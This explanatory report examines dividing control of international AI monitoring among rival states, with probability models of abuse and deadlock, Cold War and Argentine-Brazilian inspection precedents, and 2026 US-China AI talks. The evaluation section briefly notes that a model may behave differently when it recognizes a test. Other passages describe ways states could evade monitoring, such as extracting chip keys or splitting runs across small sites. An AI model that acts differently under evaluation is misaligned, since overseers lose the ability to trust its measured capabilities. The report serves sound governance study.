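# Distributed and multi-party control of international AI monitoring

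## What is AI monitoring between states, and what does it mean to divide control of it?

AI monitoring between states is the collection of information about one country's AI chips, data centers, training runs or models for the benefit of other countries, either continuously or by inspection. Researchers propose it as the basis for any agreement to limit or supervise advanced AI, because a government that restrains its own companies will want evidence that rival governments are restraining theirs. Cold War arms control is the usual precedent. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Washington and Moscow acted without waiting to trust each other, using satellites, seismic stations and on-site inspections to check each other's claims.

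Whoever runs such a system learns a great deal about everyone else and could misuse that information. To prevent this, some proposals would divide control by giving different parts of the job to rival states or independent bodies, so that no single government or international office controls the whole system.

### What a monitor would look at

Most proposals begin with hardware, because AI chips are physical objects that sit in large, power-hungry buildings, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Developers also cannot easily do without these chips, since the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

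Three targets for monitoring stand out in MIRI's *Summary* of its research. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and has drafted an agreement to bring one about.) The most basic is the location of the chips. With present technology, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. A chip could also help prove its location by replying to a signal from a server, which times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a well-resourced state could extract that key and use it to answer from a different machine somewhere else.

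Monitoring can also cover training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Their size is a count of floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An invented data center, Greywater, has 100,000 AI chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁹ a second. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations (also an invented figure), Greywater would need two million seconds, or about 23 days, to reach the limit. A verifier who knows the number and type of chips can work this out without seeing any code.

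The chip count gives only an upper bound on training, because the same chips can spend those 23 days on inference (running finished models for customers). MIRI suggests that data centers log what their chips do, and that verifiers tell training from inference by re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. Power draw and network traffic help too, because large training runs need heavy communication among chips. But watching big sites gives a cheat a reason to use small ones. Ten sites a tenth the size of Greywater could each do a tenth of the forbidden run and finish it in the same 23 days, if their owner could link them well enough.

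The third target is model evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, such as writing attack code or passing on dangerous knowledge. Of the three targets, they most directly measure the capabilities states fear, but they are also the least dependable. MIRI considers the science of evaluation immature and warns that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

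### Why states would want it, and what it leaves undone

A state might accept all this for the sake of peace. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of a government that wants credible evidence that a rival's civilian computers are not doing military work, or that nobody is secretly building a superintelligence. There is also a commercial motive, since companies that follow costly safety rules want proof that their competitors follow them too, and an AI disaster anywhere could set back the whole industry. The fear of exposure is a reason to refuse, because even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can give away strategic secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff".

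Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate activities that are easily confused. Monitoring is collecting information. Verification is using that information to judge whether a party keeps to the agreed rules. The party being checked is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Enforcement is making a violator stop or penalizing it, for example through sanctions or a cut-off of chip supplies. At Greywater, a camera collects footage (monitoring), a panel studies it and concludes that someone has added 5,000 undeclared chips (verification), and other bodies may then act against the violator (enforcement).

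Some schemes combine all three in one step. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a model in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. This is efficient, but it makes misuse more harmful, because a monitor that controls access can shut down a country's AI industry as well as spy on it.

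### Six powers over one data center

Control of monitoring consists of six powers: to collect information, store it, read it, order an inspection, publish a finding and change the rules. A different party can hold each one.

Suppose the Greywater data center is in one of two rival states. Engineers from both states installed its power meters and traffic sensors and maintain them together, so the states share control of collection. The readings go to an archive in a third country, whose staff store the encrypted files but cannot open them. Opening them requires keys from any three of five scientific institutes. This is a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs the consent of at least k of n parties. One month the institutes open the files and find the kind of heavy, steady power draw that training produces, but the company that runs it insists that it was serving customers. The rival state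 can then order one of the few inspections it is allowed each year. A panel of scientists from several countries hears the inspectors and decides whether to publish a finding that Greywater broke the limit. Both states must agree to any change in the limit, the list of sensors or the panel's membership.

Each power can fail in two directions, because its holder can abuse it or refuse to use it.

| Power | What a dishonest holder could do | What a refusal would cause |
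|---|---|---|
| Collect | Feed in false readings, or gather more than the agreement allows | A gap in the record |
| Store | Delete files, or copy them for an intelligence service | Nobody can check past activity |
| Read | Learn a rival's methods and capacity | Warning signs sit unexamined |
| Order an inspection | Harass a competitor, or use visits to spy | A suspected site stays closed |
| Publish a finding | Accuse an innocent state, or clear a guilty one | Insiders know of a violation and cannot act on it |
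| Change the rules | Loosen limits for itself and tighten them for others | Rules fall behind the technology |

Dividing one power can be worthless if one party still holds all of another. For example, five key holders cannot protect the monitoring data if the engineers who installed the sensors kept a private feed. The power to change the rules matters most, since its holder can reassign the other five powers. The founders also cannot fix the rules permanently at the start. MIRI expects that states will have to revise which chips count as AI hardware as better algorithms let weaker chips do more.

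### The two fears, and four designs

People propose dividing control because they fear capture, in which one party gains effective control of a monitoring body, or of its data, and uses it for its own ends. A single global monitor would hold an inventory of every country's advanced chips and know much of what they are used for. A state that captured it could hold rivals to the limits, secretly exempt itself and, in the worst case, make its lead permanent. Capture can also take less obvious forms. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that standards written by American institutions for American products have already become tools of industrial policy, protecting some firms and making export controls seem more legitimate. His complaint concerns two of the six powers, making the rules and publishing the findings.

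The opposite fear is paralysis, because every party whose consent is required is a veto point that can block an action by refusing or failing to respond. At Greywater, a violation could go unpunished because three institutes withheld their keys, the host state refused to admit inspectors, or the panel split. Delay alone might be enough, since the forbidden run takes 23 days and a two-month dispute over whether inspectors may enter would outlast it by more than a month.

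Four designs recur in the proposals. Under mutual inspection, staff from each state inspect the other's sites, so the inspectors are the people with the most reason to be suspicious. Multi-key access locks the collected data so that several key holders must act together to read it. In federated verification, separate national or independent bodies each verify part of the system under a common standard and rely on each other's findings. Rotating oversight regularly or randomly replaces the people or states that hold an oversight post, which leaves less time to bribe or pressure them. These designs divide different powers. Mutual inspection mainly divides the power to collect data and order visits, while multi-key access divides the power to read the data. An agreement could use several designs at once.

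### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and any serious monitoring system would need both. They have begun to talk, but neither has announced a right to inspect the other's chips, data centers or models, or a duty to hand over data about them.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that involve national security. That same week, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for further measures, including systems that would let governments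 verify each other's commitments.

The outcome of the summit in Washington a few days later was closer to Bessent's version. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave matching accounts, except that the White House preferred the term "super intelligence". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other. The channel could still help in a crisis, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into the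 other's infrastructure and the first country's government needed to explain that this was not an attack. But it transfers none of the six powers, because each government still decides for itself what has happened at home and whether to use the channel.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Asked there what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said the two had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day he told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain, when negotiations would start or how the guardrails would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that no major military operation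 should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work in practice.

The United States is open to bilateral talks on AI but firmly opposes global governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Trump has also spoken against "globalist regulation", while conceding that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange information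 on how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his argument that an American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. These statements suggest that Washington objects to an international authority above it. Reciprocal inspection between two states would be different, but the administration has not publicly offered it.

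China speaks more warmly of cooperation but is no more specific. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That official account includes no offer of access to Chinese sites. Beijing is wary partly because the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Amodei argues for slowing AI development but also proposes measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing is therefore likely to also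 judge such safety proposals by their competitive effects. According to Dong, even a sincere Chinese safety pledge does very little to reassure American officials without outside verification.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks. Any monitoring scheme would probably need third countries to store data, hold keys or sit on panels, and many candidates have already joined an American-led or Chinese-led group. Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led declaration on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. A few states have ties to both sides. Kazakhstan belongs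 to both groups, and Singapore, a Pax Silica signatory, still pursues practical AI cooperation with Beijing.

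## How does adding parties change the risk of abuse and the risk of deadlock?

Adding a party to a decision makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely if the decision then requires one more consent. If the number of required consents stays the same, deadlock becomes less likely but abuse becomes easier, because an abuser has one more party to try to corrupt. A simple probability model shows how large these effects are.

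Suppose n parties share one of the six powers, such as the power to read Greywater's encrypted files, and any k of them can use it together. Each party can fail in two ways. With probability p, it consents to an improper request because an outsider has captured it. With probability q, it fails to approve a justified request, perhaps because it is self-interested or cautious, answers too late, or has lost its key. We assume for now that the parties fail independently, so one party's failure doesn't change the probability of another's.

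### From one party to seven

When an action requires approval from k of n parties, abuse requires at least k captured parties. Deadlock requires n − k + 1 refusals, because only k − 1 parties then remain willing to act. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three refusals are enough to cause deadlock.

The chance that an outsider controls i particular parties and none of the others is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) ways to pick i parties out of n. Adding up every case with enough captured parties gives the risk of abuse, and the same reasoning gives the risk of deadlock:

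P(abuse) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

P(deadlock) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to n

Let p and q both be 0.1. These values are illustrative, since there is no record of international AI monitoring from which to estimate them. A single party carries a 0.1 risk of abuse and a 0.1 risk of deadlock. If three parties must all consent, the risk of abuse falls to 0.1³, or 0.001, but the risk of deadlock rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If consent from any two of the three is enough, both risks are 0.028.

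| Rule | Risk of abuse | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0002 | 0.026 |
| 7-of-7 | 0.0000001 | 0.52 |

Even experts can underestimate the risk of deadlock when every party is needed. For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to the results among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share and nobody could read the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association reran the election and decided to require only two of the three shares in future, according to heise online's *WTF*. In the model, that change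 cuts the risk of deadlock by a factor of almost ten but makes abuse 28 times as likely.

### How to choose k

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modeled a committee whose members vote on projects and sometimes misjudge whether they are good or bad. Raising k, the number of votes needed to approve a project, blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. Enlarging the committee while k stays the same lets more of both through.

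If a fourth party joins a 2-of-3 arrangement and two consents are still enough, the risk of abuse rises from 0.028 to 0.052 and the risk of deadlock falls to 0.004. If the founders require three consents instead, the risk of abuse falls to 0.004 and the risk of deadlock rises to 0.052. To lower both risks, they have to add two parties and raise the number of required consents by one, which gives 3-of-5 and then 4-of-7. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that the best number of required consents grows more slowly than the committee, and half as fast when members are equally prone to both kinds of error. Adding parties this way helps only if members are fairly reliable. If each party had a 60% chance of being corrupt, moving from one party to 2-of-3 would raise the risk of abuse from 0.6 to about 0.65.

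The right k also depends on how harmful each failure would be. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers the risk of abuse by 0.027 and raises the risk of deadlock by 0.243, so it is worthwhile only if an abuse would do more than nine times as much harm as a deadlock. Similarly, 1-of-3 is better than 2-of-3 only if a deadlock would do more than nine times as much harm as an abuse. Both comparisons assume that proper and improper requests are equally common. The harm from a deadlock depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the parties fail to reach a decision.

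### When the parties are not independent

The figures so far are for parties that fail separately. If there is also a 2% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, lets an outsider capture every party at once, the risk of abuse under 3-of-3 becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is 21 times the earlier figure. Under 5-of-7 it becomes about 0.020, roughly a hundred times the earlier figure. Adding parties cannot bring the risk below 2%, so the founders would reduce it far more by removing the shared flaw than by adding parties.

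Political blocs weaken the arrangement in a different way. Suppose the seven parties are three American allies, three Chinese allies and one neutral state, and each bloc always votes together. There are then only three decision-makers, each of which an outsider captures with probability 0.1 and each of which refuses with probability 0.1. Under 5-of-7, one bloc and the neutral state have only four votes, so nothing happens unless both blocs agree, and the neutral state's vote never matters. The risk of deadlock rises from 0.026 to 0.19, and the risk of abuse rises from 0.0002 to 0.01. A two-member council that needs both votes has the same risks, so the five extra seats reduce neither.

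Lowering the requirement to 4-of-7 means that any two of the three groups are enough. Both risks are then 0.028, as under 2-of-3. But the neutral state, which holds one seat in seven, now has as much voting power as a bloc with three seats. Under 5-of-7, a bloc that wanted to abuse the system would have to capture its main rival. Under 4-of-7, it could bribe or threaten the neutral state instead, which is probably much easier. The 0.028 figure is optimistic because it is based on all three groups being equally hard to capture.

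Great powers are likely to insist on a veto anyway. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposal to put a security processor on every AI chip to enforce rules that governments could update. They consider letting k of n votes approve an update, but point out that other states could then collude against one major power, for example by slowing a type of chip used mostly by that country. Each major power would therefore want enough votes to block an update alone, which takes n − k + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie put it at n − k, which is one too few). They also consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect the state to make them vote as a bloc.

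*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, proposes an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. They must reach consensus on all proactive decisions, which is a 2-of-2 rule that gives each a veto. Other states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues favor keeping the number of required consents low so that the agreement can respond quickly. The model supports this preference, since a five-member council that needed unanimity would deadlock 41% of the time, compared with 19% for two members.

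### Capture as a purchase

The model treats capture as random, but a real attacker chooses its targets and weighs the price. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models an outsider who offers committee members bribes to approve a project. Every member already knows whether the project is good, so extra members add no information, but they are still worth having because they make the committee more expensive to bribe.

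Under unanimity, the outsider must split its money among all n members and satisfy even the most honest of them. It gives up on bribery once μₙ/n ≤ S/v, where μₙ is how corruptible the most honest of n members is likely to be, S is the most good or harm the project could do to society, and v is what approval is worth to the outsider. Suppose the members' average corruptibility, μ, is high enough that μv/S = 9. If all members were equally corruptible, it would take nine of them to deter the outsider. If their corruptibility varied widely (following an exponential distribution), three would be enough, because even a small committee would probably include someone quite honest. Threats call for a larger committee or better protection for its members, because an outsider who gets its way has to pay the bribes it offered but never has to carry out its threats.

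Rules that require less than unanimity are vulnerable to a form of bribery that the binomial sums don't account for. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite a result by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that an outsider can capture a committee with such a rule at almost no cost if votes are public. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the outsider offers each member a large reward for voting yes if that vote is decisive, and a trivial reward if it isn't. If each member expects the other two to accept, no single vote can change the result, so all three vote yes for the trivial reward and the outsider never pays the large one. Secret ballots make this harder because the outsider cannot tell who kept the bargain.

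This model does not show that monitoring bodies should require unanimity, because it assumes the outsider always wants a yes vote. A state that is cheating on an AI agreement wants to block inspections, findings and tighter limits, and under unanimity it needs to capture only one party to do so. Under a 5-of-7 rule, an attacker needs five parties to force a decision through and three to block one. Under a 4-of-7 rule, it needs four for either.

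### Veto players

States usually refuse a proposal when it would leave them worse off, so refusals are not random either. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced a theory based on this point in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change requires an alternative that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such alternatives the winset.

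Suppose the current limit on training runs is 10²⁶ operations. State A wants a limit of 10²⁵ and state B wants 10²⁴, and each prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal, measured in powers of ten. A will accept any new limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and B any between 10²² and 10²⁶. The overlap, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, is called the winset. If state C, which wants a looser limit of 10²⁷, also gains a veto, no new limit is acceptable to all three and the current one stays. If the new veto goes instead to state D, whose ideal lies between those of A and B, the winset doesn't change, because D accepts every limit that both A and B accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption.

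The theory predicts that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their wishes move further apart. It also becomes harder when each veto player is more united internally, since a divided government leaves more room for a deal. Because of absorption, the number of members on a monitoring council is a misleading guide to how hard its rules are to change. One extreme state with a veto could freeze the rules completely, while twenty moderate states could receive vetoes without making the rules any harder to change, as long as their views lay between those of Washington and Beijing.

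*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that a member who habitually refuses also raises the share of the other members who must agree. If one party in a six-party parliament opposes everything, a rule that requires four of six votes in effect requires four of the other five. In the k-of-n model, one permanent refuser turns 5-of-7 into 5-of-6 and raises the risk of deadlock from 0.026 to 0.114. Absence has the same effect when a rule counts all members rather than only those who vote. With a quarter of the members away, an absolute majority requires two-thirds of those present, and with half away it requires all of them.

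European integration offers some evidence for the theory. For years, an informal agreement gave every government in the Council of Ministers a veto. Tsebelis notes that after the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the member states adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But the governments had changed the voting rule because they wanted a single market, so the new rule was not the only cause of this progress.

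The evidence from national constitutions is more contested. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, scored 94 democracies on how hard their constitutions are to amend and found that the more rigid ones had fewer significant amendments. Flexible rules allowed major change but did not guarantee it. An earlier study of 790 constitutions by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found no significant effect of amendment rules and attributed the differences to each country's "amendment culture". Tsebelis objects that they measured culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which partly measures what they wanted to explain. He excluded non-democracies from his own study because their governments may ignore the constitution. Great powers can ignore treaties too, so his result may apply only weakly to an AI agreement.

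Veto player theory also predicts that officials and judges gain freedom to act on their own when the veto players cannot agree to overrule them. A deadlocked monitoring council could therefore leave its inspectors with more power than anyone intended, making them more attractive targets for capture. Scher and colleagues guard against this by allowing either council member to veto a decision of the treaty's technical staff, but this also lets each government block decisions it merely finds inconvenient.

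### Detecting violations and acting on them

Raising k protects against improper action, but the main danger in detection is that nobody notices a violation. Suppose three monitors watch Greywater independently, and each misses 30% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of periods without a violation. (These numbers are illustrative too.) If any one of them can raise an alarm, a violation goes unnoticed only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. However, false alarms then occur in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of periods without a violation.

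Requiring monitors to agree would reduce this benefit. If two of the three monitors had to agree, they would miss about 22% of violations. If all three had to agree, they would miss 66%, more than twice as many as a single monitor. A rule that protects well against the misuse of secret data can therefore be very bad at detecting cheating. The gain from extra monitors also depends on their independence, since three teams that all read the same faulty power meter are no better than one.

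Real violations would probably be rare, so most alarms would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 14%. If 10 of 1,000 monthly checks coincided with a violation, the any-one rule would catch nearly all 10 but would also produce about 141 false alarms, or more than 14 for every real one. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, not directly to a penalty. Sah and Stiglitz describe a suitable arrangement, a hierarchy in which higher levels examine only what lower levels have passed on. Here, a panel would study about 150 cases instead of 1,000 and could require broad agreement before accusing anyone.

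### A threshold for each power

Since the costs of abuse and refusal differ so much, each of the six powers may need its own k.

| Power | Costlier failure | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | A gap, because nobody can go back and measure the past | Each rival can record with its own sensors |
| Store | Loss of the only copy, provided that strong encryption protects the files | Several archives, any one of which is enough |
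| Read | Both: nobody can unlearn a secret, but unread files can hide a violation | A middling threshold, such as 3-of-5 |
| Order an inspection | A suspected site stays closed | One party is enough, with a yearly limit to prevent harassment |
| Publish a finding | A false accusation, if it can trigger sanctions | More than a bare majority of scientists who take no government's orders |
| Change the rules | Abuse, because the holder can reassign the other powers | Both blocs must agree |

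Scher and colleagues set different approval thresholds for different actions. A training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so either can block it. Once the run has begun, the technical staff can pause it on their own if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Lasting changes to the limits need both governments' approval, but the head of the technical staff can alone make an urgent change that lasts 30 days. Starting a dangerous run is therefore harder than stopping one, and an urgent change lasts long enough to cover a 23-day run like Greywater's.

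A single power may need two approval thresholds. Aarne and Petrie suggest that new rules for chips should require every approver's signature, while a smaller share, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules when talks stall. They acknowledge that unanimity has a serious drawback, because it lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

When one decision depends on another, the risk of refusal accumulates even if each decision has its own threshold. At Greywater, three of five institutes must open the files, the host state must admit the inspectors, and the panel must publish its finding. Suppose the panel has seven members and decides by majority, and every party still refuses 10% of the time. The institutes then block the process in 0.9% of cases, the panel in 0.3%, and the host state in 10%. Altogether, about 11% of justified cases fail, nearly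 all because of the host state's veto, so adding institutes or scientists would barely reduce the failure rate.

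## How would rival states inspect each other's AI facilities?

Under mutual inspection, each state would send its own staff to the other's data centers and chip plants. This suits two governments that distrust both each other and any third party, because each relies on what its own people see. But the host would control the gates, roads and power supply that the inspectors depend on. Two nuclear inspection arrangements show how states have coped with this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) ran one from 1988 to 2001, and Argentina and Brazil still run the other.

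### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

AI inspectors would have difficulty telling permitted work from forbidden work, since both can run on the same chips. Inspectors faced a similar difficulty under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. A factory in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. Their main differences were the number of stages and 20 centimeters in the length of the second stage.

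The negotiators solved this by letting up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant for up to 13 years. The inspectors watched its gates day and night and patrolled the fence, but could not go inside. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. The United States made no lookalike missile, but for reciprocity it accepted Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

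Hercules, like most owners of AI data centers, was a private company. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left its plant each week, and that the Soviet inspectors could check every one on its way out, at first with a tape measure. It quotes the American general in charge as promising that escorts would always accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". According to the Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, each inspection report had two originals, one for each government, so neither side could quietly alter the record.

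The arrangement was expensive for so few sites. In one month the US Air Force flew ten planeloads of supplies to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, and Soviet crews built three dormitories and an office block beside the plant. The 30 Americans lived on two and a half acres and worked 12-hour shifts. To leave the compound, they had to ask a day ahead and accept an escort, and their hosts often refused these requests.

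The hosts also obstructed the inspection itself. The Americans' most important instrument was CargoScan, which took X-ray images of missiles inside closed canisters. In February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way the Americans stored its tapes. On March 1 they declined to move a missile-carrying railcar into the scanner, and the two sides agreed to leave it in a building where the Americans could watch it. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that on March 9 the Soviets sent out this railcar and two more, all unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, which was the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Experts from both governments then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

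The inspectors could not force the Soviets to use the scanner, but they knew at once that the Soviets had refused. They could still have a canister opened instead, and they did so on March 9. A standing commission in Geneva already handled disputes about the gates, and both governments wanted the treaty to survive. The gap in scanning lasted about a month, which matters little when the fear is a slow build-up of missiles, but an AI data center like Greywater could finish its 23-day forbidden run in that time.

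Monitoring at the two plants ended on May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, the 9M729, it had no resident inspectors to consult. Russia replied that the missile's range put it outside the treaty and refused an inspection, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The United States left the treaty in 2019.

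### Neighbors who check each other's reactors

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Since the early 1990s, it has checked that both countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, which ABACC calls "crossed" inspections. According to ABACC, it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, drawing on 98 inspectors.

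In *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, Marzo, one of the agency's officials, recalls that Argentina and Brazil originally planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. The two governments instead created the agency, which they share equally at every level. Two Argentines and two Brazilians sit on its governing commission, an Argentine and a Brazilian run each technical department together, and the post of secretary general changes nationality every year. The inspectors are not permanent staff. Governments propose names, the commission approves a list, and the agency's secretariat picks a team from it for each visit, so neither government decides alone who will inspect its neighbor or when.

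Two of ABACC's rules would matter for AI. The first sets how often inspectors visit a site using written criteria, such as the amount and type of nuclear material there, so a routine inspection needs no political decision. The second opens military sites to inspection. Brazil had an enrichment plant on a navy base, and Marzo says unannounced visits there caused many practical difficulties because of military rank and secrets, but inspectors still went.

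Argentina and Brazil were in a much easier situation than the United States and China. Their delegations had visited each other's enrichment plants several years before ABACC existed, and most of the sites were small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspects the same sites and must reach its own conclusions, so the two countries would have to deceive it as well if they colluded. Having both agencies inspect was wasteful at first. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium.

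ABACC's inspection teams would also be hard to copy for AI. The agency tries to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who knows that kind of plant from the inside, because that person is more likely to notice an undeclared change. For AI, that could mean sending an engineer from a leading Chinese laboratory into an American competitor's data center.

### What sixty years of treaties have in common

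In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from an April 2026 workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4%, about ten times the bilateral rate. They argue that multilateral treaties use institutions more often because a hundred states cannot easily organize visits to each other as two can, and because accused states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

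*Who Watches?*, by a second team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), gives the underlying count for the same 99 mechanisms. States inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 53% of the 38 multilateral ones, so mutual inspection is the most common method even in larger treaties. Institutions ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms but carried out nine of the database's 13 challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at a party's request.

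These figures describe what governments agreed to and don't measure which inspectors caught more cheating. The mechanisms also aren't independent cases, because several come from the same treaty and the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated many of the best-known bilateral ones. The 95% may therefore partly reflect the habits of two governments. Still, the pattern suggests that a US-China agreement would begin with mutual inspection and would need an institution once many other countries joined.

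Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor setting up an institution from the start for a worldwide AI treaty. They would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with inspections as a backup, partly because institutions have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states have when inspecting each other. They also say AI differs from older weapons in three ways. The same chip cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, while sarin has no civilian use. AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, far faster than chemical weapons do. A nuclear or chemical weapons inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. This pay gap could create a security problem, since an inspector might later sell what they had learned to an employer in the industry.

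### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines mutual inspection with a central institution. Under Article III, the United States and China are the two members of the Executive Council, and each can veto its decisions and those of the technical body beneath it. They also pay for the technical body, appoint its head for four years and can recall that person. The head's emergency changes lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval, so either government can end an urgent restriction by withholding its consent.

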